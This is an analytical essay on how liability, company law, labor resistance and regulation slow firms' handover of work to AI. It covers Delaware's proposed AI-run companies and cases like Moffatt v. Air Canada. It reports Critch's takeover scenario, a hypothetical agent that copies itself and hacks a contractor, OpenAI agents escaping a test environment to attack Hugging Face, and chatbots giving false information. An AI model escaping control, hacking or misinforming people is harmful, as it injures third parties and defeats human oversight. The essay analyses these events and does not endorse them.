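# Liability, labor resistance and regulation as brakes on handing firm functions to AI

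## What is being handed over, and what could slow it?

Handing over firm functions to AI means transferring a company's tasks, and then its decisions, from people to AI systems. A function is any recurring work that a company has to get done, such as payroll, purchasing or settling insurance claims. Software has done parts of this work for decades, mostly by following rules that people wrote in advance. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out work in many steps and takes actions, such as sending messages or spending money, with little human direction. A company that buys one can hand over the judgment in a job as well as the routine work.

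Several forces act as brakes on handing firm functions to AI by forbidding it, making it more costly or slowing it down. Company law usually expects a human being on the board. Courts make firms pay for harm, some statutes require a person to make or review certain decisions, and professional bodies reserve work for people who hold their licenses. Unions bargain over who does what, and customers who dislike dealing with a machine can leave. How well these brakes work matters beyond the labor market, because some writers on AI risk describe a future in which large companies run with no human direction.

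### A claims department, stage by stage

An adjuster is the employee who decides whether an insurer owes money on a claim, and how much. When AI is only a tool, the adjuster asks it to summarize a surveyor's report or estimate the price of a new roof, then reads the file and decides. The adjuster can still decide correctly if the tool makes a mistake.

Once the AI acts under review, it reads the claim file, checks the policy, asks the claimant for missing photographs and drafts both the letter and the payment. The adjuster approves each draft or sends it back. Later the AI may run the whole function, paying claims up to a limit, refusing others and answering complaints, with no person looking at a claim before payment. A claims manager sets the limit, reads the monthly totals and occasionally checks a file.

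A firm has no human direction once AI has also taken over the manager's job, pricing, investment and the jobs above them. AI systems then decide what the company insures, how hard it fights a doubtful claim and which software will replace them. There may still be a board, but it receives AI-written reports on decisions AI has already made, and approves them.

Most of these moves change nothing on paper. The person who signs keeps formal authority, the recognized right to make a decision, but actual authority lies with whoever's judgment settles the outcome. An adjuster who approves 40 drafts in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. At 400 drafts a day that falls to 72 seconds, and the adjuster may still hold all of the formal authority while exercising very little actual authority, a condition known as nominal oversight. Real oversight depends on whether the adjuster would notice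 a bad draft, and a low rejection rate doesn't show this by itself, since the drafts may be good.

Few studies measure how people and AI divide decisions. One is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This division leaves a programmer in control of the work's purpose. It would leave an insurance adjuster with much less control, because deciding how to handle a claim includes judging whether a slow leak counts as sudden damage, and that judgment determines whether the claim is paid.

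### The production web

Writers on AI risk worry about where this handover could end, and Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes one such ending in some detail. In Critch's story, technology companies start to sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that automate less fall behind, so they automate more too, in some cases replacing even the chief executive. The mostly automated firms trade with one another faster than human-run firms can, and over time they form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. Their goals are left over from the software's early tuning for good business practice, and are buried in parameters that nobody can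 read. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Regulators no longer have a paper trail to follow, and cheap goods are so plentiful that nobody can make a case for harm. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run out.

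Critch tells more than one version of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and the stricter ones fall behind. The ending is the same each time, which is meant to show that the pressure to produce remains after somebody blocks one route. Aligning or shutting down a single company or AI system may therefore achieve little.

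Two steps in Critch's story look weaker than the rest. Automation alone does not make a company drift from human interests, since a firm with no employees could in principle still do what its shareholders want. Critch must also assume that the software's goals are opaque and slightly wrong, and that nobody corrects them while correction is still possible. The second weak step is the failure of liability, which Critch attributes to courts relying on the consumer welfare standard. That standard is an antitrust test of whether business conduct hurts consumers, and a policyholder whose claim an automated insurer wrongly refuses can sue for the money without it. The competitive step is harder to dismiss, and much of the gradual disempowerment argument, which extends the worry from firms to states and culture, also depends on it.

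### How far it has gone where little stands in the way

Few kinds of skilled work face weaker brakes on automation than software development inside an AI company. Nobody needs a license to write code, few American programmers work under a union contract, and customers seldom know or care who wrote the product. Engineers can also test code before anyone relies on it, so the only harm from many mistakes is lost time.

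Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 2026, is the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The amended filing attributes to Claude over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the average for 2024. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported a share of 80%. These figures measure how much code was produced, and a person may still have chosen the purpose of nearly all of it. But nobody reads 45 times as much code with the same care, so machines have presumably taken over some of the checking as well.

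Research involves more open-ended choices than coding, and its handover to AI is less advanced but moving fast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regular figures on how much of the company's AI research AI performs. Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) gives the results. Claude "led" 26% of the research and development work in August, up from 1% or less in February and March. In August it collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

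"Led" has a fairly exact meaning. The technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic used a scale running from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. To place its own work on the scale, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then examined how each kind of work was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic's own models therefore rated Claude's role, and outsiders have limited means of checking the result. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

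The figures on supervision are at least as informative about the handover as the 26%. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic system screened every action before it happened and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and, according to IT之家, flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. People at Anthropic designed this arrangement and can change it, but AI does most of the week-to-week monitoring.

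None of this shows in the company's formal structure. The S-1 lists a human chief executive and a trust whose human trustees will have the power to elect a majority of the directors. A special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Competition affects Anthropic much as it does the firms in Critch's story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan that depends on AI improving AI, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

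These percentages come from a company that builds the tool, understands it better than any customer does and has strong reasons to use it, so it would be a mistake to apply them to an insurer. They are better evidence of what happens when the technology is good enough and almost nothing else is in the way.

### Four ways a brake can act

Some brakes prohibit firms from handing certain functions to AI, whatever the savings might be. One is the natural-person requirement, the rule of company law that a director or other office-holder must be a human being. Another is sectoral licensing, when it lets only licensed persons or approved firms do certain work, such as prescribing drugs or giving legal advice.

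More often, the law allows automation but makes it more expensive. If an automated claims system wrongly refuses to pay for urgent repairs and the house floods again, the insurer may owe damages, and its own liability insurance will cost more afterwards. A human-decision rule requires that a person make, review or be able to overturn a given kind of decision. It both forbids full automation of that decision and adds a reviewer's wages to the cost of automating most of it.

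A union can hold something closer to a veto through a collective agreement, a contract with one or more employers that sets terms for all the workers it covers. The agreement may bar management from bringing in AI for certain work without the union's consent. Unlike a statutory ban, this is a restriction the union can lift itself, and unions are often willing to trade consent for higher pay or a promise of no layoffs. Customers can also slow adoption by leaving, which requires neither a statute nor a contract. Policyholders who hear that their insurer uses software to refuse claims may renew with another company, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the adjusters did.

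### When the saving is large enough

Leaving aside outright bans, a firm that cares about its profits will hand a function over when

saving > added liability + compliance cost + labor dispute cost + lost custom.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a similar condition. In their model, a task moves from a person to an AI when C′ + λR′ < C + λR. C and R are the cost and risk of using the person, C′ and R′ are the cost and risk of using the AI, and λ is the weight the firm puts on risk. The AI's risk is a weighted sum of unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation. The condition can be rearranged as C − C′ > λ(R′ − R), which means that the saving from using the AI must exceed the added risk, weighted by λ. The person's risk is subtracted because people make mistakes too.

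Their result describes the cheapest arrangement under stated assumptions, not a forecast, and their model leaves out political and legal responses to AI. Because the costs simply add up, the cheapest choice is normally to give the whole task to either people or the AI, so a small fall in the AI's price or error rate can switch an entire department to AI at once. The price can also fall without any technical progress, as developers spread the cost of training over more customers.

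Two of the brakes fit the model awkwardly. Banerjee and Singh treat professional licensing as a high compliance cost, which is fair where a firm can pay a licensed person to sign, but no finite cost can represent a ban that the authorities enforce. They also count workers' resistance as a risk of employing people, which makes AI look more attractive in their formula. Resistance probably does give employers a reason to automate, but a strike against the handover also adds to the cost of the handover.

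Suppose an insurer settles 100,000 claims a year (all numbers here are invented). Processing a claim costs $40 with human adjusters and $4 with AI, so the handover would save $36 a claim, or $3.6 million a year. Suppose also that the AI makes 1,000 more errors a year than the adjusters did, at an average of $2,000 each in damages and legal costs.

| Yearly amounts (illustrative) | AI makes 1,000 extra errors | AI errs at the human rate |
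|---|---|---|
| Saving | $3.6m | $3.6m |
| Added liability | $2.0m | $0 |
| Human sign-off (compliance) | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Labor dispute | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Lost custom | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Total cost of the handover | $3.9m | $1.9m |
| Decision | Wait | Hand over |

With the extra errors, the insurer would lose $0.3 million by switching to AI, so it waits. If AI errors fell to the human rate, it would gain $1.7 million. It would break even at 850 extra errors and gain from the switch at any number below that, so it would hand its claims over while the AI still made more errors than the people it replaced.

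Sign-off costs half a million dollars for 100,000 claims, or $5 a claim, an eighth of what the firm used to pay a person to handle one. If the reviewer repeated the adjuster's whole job, the review alone would cost $40 a claim and there would be no saving. The firm saves money only to the extent that the reviewer does less work than the adjuster did.

The decision also depends on the budget period, because a strike may cost $0.8 million once, while the saving recurs every year. Over two years, if the AI does not improve, the insurer saves $7.2 million. Its costs are $4.0 million in liability, $1.0 million for sign-off, $1.2 million in lost business and $0.8 million for the dispute, a total of $7.0 million. The insurer therefore hands over the work if it budgets for two years, but waits if it budgets for one.

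## Does company law require a human in charge?

Company law is the obvious place to look for an outright ban on AI running a company. A corporation acts through its board of directors. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Under the state's General Corporation Law, a board has one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A natural person is a human, whereas a company is only a legal person, which can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, also requires directors to be individuals. British law is less strict. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director who is a natural person, but the others can be companies.

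Neither rule restricts much below the board, because directors may delegate nearly everything. The insurer could therefore pass claims, pricing and investment to AI agents without replacing any director. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, needed no change in company law to open in April 2026 as an experiment with an AI agent, Luna, in charge of stock, prices and daily operations. Quinn reports that Luna also hires the employees.

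### An LLC with no members

Even the board is optional in a limited liability company (LLC), the form that many private American businesses take. The owners of an LLC, known as members, settle most questions in an operating agreement, a contract about how the company runs. The manager can be another company. The law professor Shawn Bayern noticed that such a contract could put software in control, and worked out the consequences in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). The construction goes like this:

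1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides, within any limits that the agreement sets.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will carry on even if it has no members.
4. The person resigns.

An LLC is a legal person, and its operating agreement could oblige it to act on software's output. If this arrangement works, the software controls the LLC's bank balance and contracts without becoming a legal person itself.

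The clause about carrying on without members is the weak point. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state law, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the parties can change, because the act doesn't list it among the rules they can't. A judge could easily disagree, because a legislature that sets a 90-day deadline probably doesn't expect anyone to contract out of it forever. Delaware's LLC statute also dissolves a company whose last member has gone, unless a new member joins.

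An operating agreement is also an odd concept when the LLC has no members left to agree to it. The uniform act partly addresses this by allowing the LLC itself to enforce the agreement. But nobody could amend the agreement if the software broke, and banks want to know which people are behind an account. In a variant that avoids having no members, two LLCs each become the other's sole member before the human leaves. Each LLC then has a member, but a court that disliked the first version would be unlikely to favor the second.

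An ordinary business has little reason to try either, because the person who walks away also gives up the profits. The construction would suit a criminal, or perhaps an AI system that had paid someone to set up a company for it. For ordinary firms handing management to AI, it matters more that an owner can stay and collect the profits while software runs the company. The legal technologist John Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. He repeats the point in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), written with Delaware's Secretary of State.

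### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An AI system therefore cannot own property or bring a lawsuit in those states. The statutes cover much more than software. Idaho's also excludes animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes land and bodies of water.

These statutes do very little to slow the handover. An insurer can let AI run its claims department without the AI being a legal person, because the insurer already is one. The same is true of Bayern's LLC. The statutes do prevent AI systems from holding assets directly, without a company, but no firm has an obvious interest in that.

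Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, addresses the question more directly. It would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager of a company, as well as declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. A bill in Missouri has similar terms. Because such a ban covers managers as well as directors, it would close the gap in LLC law. It would still allow a human manager to do whatever the software recommends. It also might not apply to companies formed elsewhere, since American courts normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

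### Argentina and Delaware

By contrast, bills in Argentina and Delaware would create new kinds of company for AI. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the general companies law, in force since 1972. Its most discussed part would create what officials call non-human corporations. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the original text, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports a substantial retreat from it in August. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft bill from June, proposes an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

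| | Argentina's non-human corporation | Delaware's AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages | AI agents, in the May text; after the August change, a responsible natural or legal person must have control over the systems | An AI agent chosen by the company's only member |
| Who owes the debts | The company; a human promoter also answers without limit for its obligations at formation | The AIC alone, with exceptions for underfunding, fraud, willful lawbreaking and business outside its stated purpose |
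| Compulsory humans | A legal representative, the promoter and, where money-laundering rules apply, a compliance officer | A representative of the member, a contact for the state and someone at the registered agent's office |
| Status | In the Senate; still under debate in September 2026 | A draft, not yet introduced on November 19, 2026 |

Argentina's project for non-human corporations always kept a role for humans. In the May text, the most autonomous format copied the decentralized autonomous organization, a body whose rules run as software on a blockchain. It could operate without shareholders, but it needed a human representative for any act that required a person's signature. Directors who configured or supervised an AI system also remained answerable for what it did. Daniel Vítolo, former head of the country's company regulator, played down the practical effect of non-human corporations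 in an interview for Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) and thought the press had exaggerated what the bill contained.

The bill still met resistance. Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that when the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee in June, he faced doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. On August 19 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that somebody would have to be responsible for every automated company. El Día interpreted this as ruling out companies with no human participation.

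That reading may be too generous. Bullrich spoke of physical persons, but also of a management body that includes at least one *legal* person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company. If the final wording allows that, the responsible party for an AI-run company could be a firm that supplies responsible parties, and a human would appear only on that second firm's board. *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026) reports that by the end of August the government was still negotiating changes to find the votes. In September, experts interviewed by the news agency EFE for *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) described the bill as a leap into the void.

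Delaware's draft is more radical about management but more careful about nearly everything else. It would require an AIC to have an AI manager, whereas Delaware's corporations need a human on the board. The AI manager makes decisions "without routine human supervision or intervention" and must record each action in a signed log. If the AIC loses its manager, its member must run the business until it designates a new AI agent, which it has 30 days to do. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for that long.

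Bayern's method would fail here because an AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement may not change that rule. An AIC also can't be a member of another AIC, which prevents chains of them. However, the member can be a Delaware LLC, which doesn't need a human manager. Applicants for the trial must be entities, which the draft defines to exclude individuals, so an organization would own every AIC in the trial. The AIC's own structure guarantees only one human, the "member representative", who acts for the member. The draft doesn't require that person to monitor the AI agent.

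The trial is narrow. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would admit applicants to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test with exemptions from certain rules. The program would last 30 months and each test at most 24. Banking is excluded. The AIC may test its product only with a counterparty that is also an entity. Under these terms, Andon Market could supply another shop but could not sell to individual shoppers.

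Within those limits, applicants can choose which regulations and licensing requirements to seek relief from, though the agency in charge of each rule can refuse. Nobody can appeal the committee's decisions in court. Records that participants submit to the committee would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so outsiders might learn little about how the companies behaved beyond what the committee chose to publish.

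The bill will probably come before the legislature in 2027. On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor about it, demanding documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer warned the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

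### Is it better to give AI a legal form?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business anyway, so the law should put them in a form that courts can recognize. A named company gives an injured party someone to sue, and a capital requirement means there is some money to collect. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks if no such form exists. Milei made much the same argument for the Argentine bill, and Vítolo has proposed legal personality for AI as a way to regulate it.

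These advocates have a stake in AICs. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the AIC framework. Corporate taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the formation fees that AICs could generate. Each AIC would also pay an annual tax of $1,000.

The named defendant is a weaker argument for the AIC than it seems, because a supplier cheated by an ordinary LLC's AI agent can already sue the LLC. The AIC adds money and proof. An ordinary LLC can operate with almost nothing in the bank, but an AIC must hold cash at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by at least that amount. The member must make up any shortfall, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty themselves.

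Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, which is hard to establish when the wrongdoer is software. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent can derive from its training, and that the agent intended whatever consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A supplier's lawyer could rely on these presumptions instead of arguing about what a language model actually knew or intended.

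*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal for cases with no obvious defendant. In its hypothetical, a household's AI agent launches 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and one of the systems breaks into a defense contractor's network. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the rest accepts the blame. The article argues that courts need "thin" identity, which links each action to a human who can answer for it. They also need "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another so that courts can penalize whichever one made the decision.

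Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable humans own and AI systems run. The owner gives a top-level AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no contract or payment counts as the A-corp's act without a certificate. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents. The certificates provide thin identity by tying every certified action to an owner, who could be liable for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

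Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. An AI system needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and in this scheme it holds them through the A-corp. A manager that gives authority to an agent with different goals may lose those resources, so it has reason to choose agents carefully and audit them. A-corps that delegate badly run out of money. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, and a fine should deter them because it leaves them less to spend on those goals.

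That mechanism might well produce companies that respond to fines. But it selects for coherence and thrift whatever a company's goals are, and a company that is good at keeping resources from everyone who doesn't share its goals is uncomfortably close to a member of Critch's production web. The fines also have to be large relative to the gains, and the A-corp has to own enough to pay them, a general difficulty with liability for AI agents. Human ownership helps only if the owners can still judge what the company is doing. Arbel and colleagues recognize that firms might not volunteer for any of this, and argue that the law would have to compel them.

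The best-known opponents of the Argentine bill, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, object to the whole idea. Harari argued that a company without a clearly accountable human creates the liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan with the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. But humans ran that company at every level, so its history is a better argument against companies too powerful for any court to control than against companies without people.

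Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop. That view is compatible with supporting the AIC, since the legal person in Delaware's scheme is the company, although the draft stretches its definition of "person" to cover an AI agent acting as manager. Harari's point about accountability is harder to answer, because the threat of prison deters human executives but not software, and capital requirements replace only the financial part of deterrence.

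Critics disagree about whether Delaware's liability shield protects too much or too little. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers it excessively generous and poorly justified, TechSpot reports. Another law professor, Ann Lipton, doubts that it would deliver the intended protection, as Jenkins notes in *Alternative Entities* (2026). The text partly supports both views. It frees the member from debts that arise solely from being a member, even when the AIC injures a stranger who never agreed to that limit. But the member can still be liable under other law for its own conduct, and carelessly choosing or configuring the agent is arguably wrongful conduct. The exception for willful lawbreaking is also wide, because it includes conduct that the member *should* have known was of a prohibited kind. If courts read those passages broadly, an AIC would protect its owner much less than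 the advertisement suggests.

### What a nominal director costs

If neither proposal passes and every company must keep a human director, the insurer in the earlier example, which saves $3.6 million a year, could pay someone $20,000 a year to sit on its board and approve whatever the AI systems propose. That fee is a little over half of one percent of the saving, so on these numbers the natural-person requirement would cause almost no delay in the handover.

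People were selling their services as nominal directors long before AI. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court disqualified a resident of Sark, a small Channel Island, who had been a director of more than a thousand companies. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can give each of a thousand companies only two hours. The companies had a natural person on the board, as the law required, but for practical purposes that person was not directing them. The eventual disqualification shows that the arrangement carried some risk for the director, though rather less for the companies.

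Directors' duties make a sham directorship riskier than the fee suggests. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the complaint supported the inference that the board had made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety. A director who never looks at an AI-run company could face the same claim. But directors can guard against it with a reporting system, and AI can produce excellent reports. A board that receives a monthly safety summary, asks two questions and records the answers in its minutes is in a far better position than Blue Bell's, even if software wrote both the summary and the answers.

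Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. But the statute describes such an expert as a *person*, which an AI agent is not. A cautious nominal director might therefore insist that a human officer or a consulting firm vouch for the software's advice. The company would then pay a second salary or a consulting fee, and the second person might not read the reports either.

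The requirement for a human director is a very weak brake on handing tasks to AI and only a slightly stronger one on handing over decisions. It still has some use, because the director keeps the legal power to stop using the software, call in an auditor or close the company. A director who has approved everything for five years can refuse in the sixth, but only if the director notices a reason to refuse and the business can function without the system.

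How well a director can check an AI-run company depends partly on time, which the law can influence. India's Companies Act bars a person from holding more than 20 directorships at once. Under such a cap, a thousand AI-run companies with one director each would need at least 50 people. Each director would have about 100 hours a year for every company, instead of the two hours available if one person directed all thousand. A willing director could use that time to read the accounts and test some of the software's decisions.

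## Who pays when a firm's AI causes harm?

Company law lets a firm hand nearly all of its work to AI, but the firm still has to pay for the harm that work causes. This liability slows the handover less than one might expect, because a firm also pays for its employees' mistakes. Liability gives the firm a reason to keep employees only as long as the AI's mistakes cost more than theirs.

### How a claim reaches the firm

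Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A firm that lets an untested AI agent send payments could be negligent even though no employee made the mistake itself. The firm can't easily object that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents that a firm ought to expect it.

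An employer is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and trained them. This rule, called vicarious liability, is hard to apply to AI because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. If courts therefore did not apply the rule to AI, firms would have a reason to automate. An employer is liable when a careless human adviser misleads a customer, but if a well-tested AI system gave the same bad advice, the employer might argue that nobody had been careless. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, objects that such an excuse would let companies shed liability as well as wages by replacing their writers, lawyers and doctors. He wants the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

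A claimant can also sue the developer. Manufacturers of defective products generally face strict liability, which applies whether or not they took reasonable care, though American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes another way to sue a vendor. A court allowed discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Vendors and their customers can agree on how to split such costs, but their contract doesn't bind the person who was harmed.

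Some claims don't require proof that the firm was careless. A policyholder whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay, for example, can sue under the policy however carefully the insurer tested its software.

### Rulings on chatbots and search summaries

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already traveled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused the refund and denied that it was liable for what a chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot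 was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. But the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the finding rested on little more than the chatbot's wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation for it. A defendant that presented test results might do better. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

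A Munich court went further on May 28 in LG München I (2026). A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview confirmed the suspicion and linked the publisher to dubious companies. None of the web pages it cited made that connection. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement for that reason, and because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google's lawyers argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a chance to disprove a false statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it.

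*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. The German court applied a form of liability that requires no fault, so careful testing would not have helped Google. The publisher won an interim injunction, not damages, and each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

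Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair-competition case. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand that the material comes from other websites. That reasoning would not help Air Canada, whose chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. It would be even less help to an insurer whose AI refused a claim, because only the insurer could have made that decision.

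American officials have also rejected the idea that the AI itself is to blame. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. At a Reuters event on September 25, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared an AI agent to a tool that does what someone tells it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* notes that he also criticized humanlike descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarizes his position as being that companies that use agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. His remarks are not law, but he had previously opposed tough action against AI companies, and the FTC has since opened an investigation into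 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What remains unsettled

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, will test the theory on a much larger harm than a misquoted fare. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents acting together for about two and a half days. The state blames OpenAI rather than the agents, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

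California has sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance after the Hugging Face hack, and no court has ruled on the claims yet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. California wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits, in addition to paying penalties. A court order could slow a company more than damages do, because the company can't weigh obeying it against the savings as it would another cost.

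Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody is quite sure. Anthropic also warns investors in its S-1 that the law on agents' acts is unclear. Some of this doubt is real, because the main American hacking statute applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and a company whose agent breaks in unprompted may not have intended it to. Most of the doubt, though, is about which company pays. The developer, the firm that deployed the agent and the customer who gave it instructions may all blame one another, but none of them is likely to avoid liability by blaming the agent.

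This uncertainty may deter individual professionals more than it deters firms. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States about when people in their field choose to consult AI tools that their organizations already provide. Six were in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Most were practitioners, and five were mainly researchers who knew such work closely.

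Fear of lawsuits, lost licenses and damaged reputations fell under one of the study's four main themes. One participant wondered whether responsibility would fall on the AI, the company or programmer that made it, or the doctor at the end of the process. Another said that clinicians carry expensive malpractice insurance and would not want an algorithm's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away". A participant in law said that some vendors offer to compensate law firms for chatbot errors, but that the lawyer remains solely responsible to the client.

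Sixteen interviews can't show how much liability matters relative to poor accuracy or clumsy software, which participants also mentioned. The comparison between professions suggests that liability isn't decisive. Lawyers risk serious consequences if software misses an important document, yet they use AI to search case files, while doctors seldom use similar tools to search patient histories. The study also concerns people who decide for themselves whether to consult AI. A doctor who bears the risk personally and gets little of the saving has good reason to decline. The hospital, which gets the saving, could promise to cover the doctor's losses or redesign the job so that the doctor no longer makes that choice.

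### Europe's new product rules

The European Union is about to make developers easier to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Developers will be strictly liable for defects that injure people, damage private property or destroy personal data. A developer that keeps control of its product through updates can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning.

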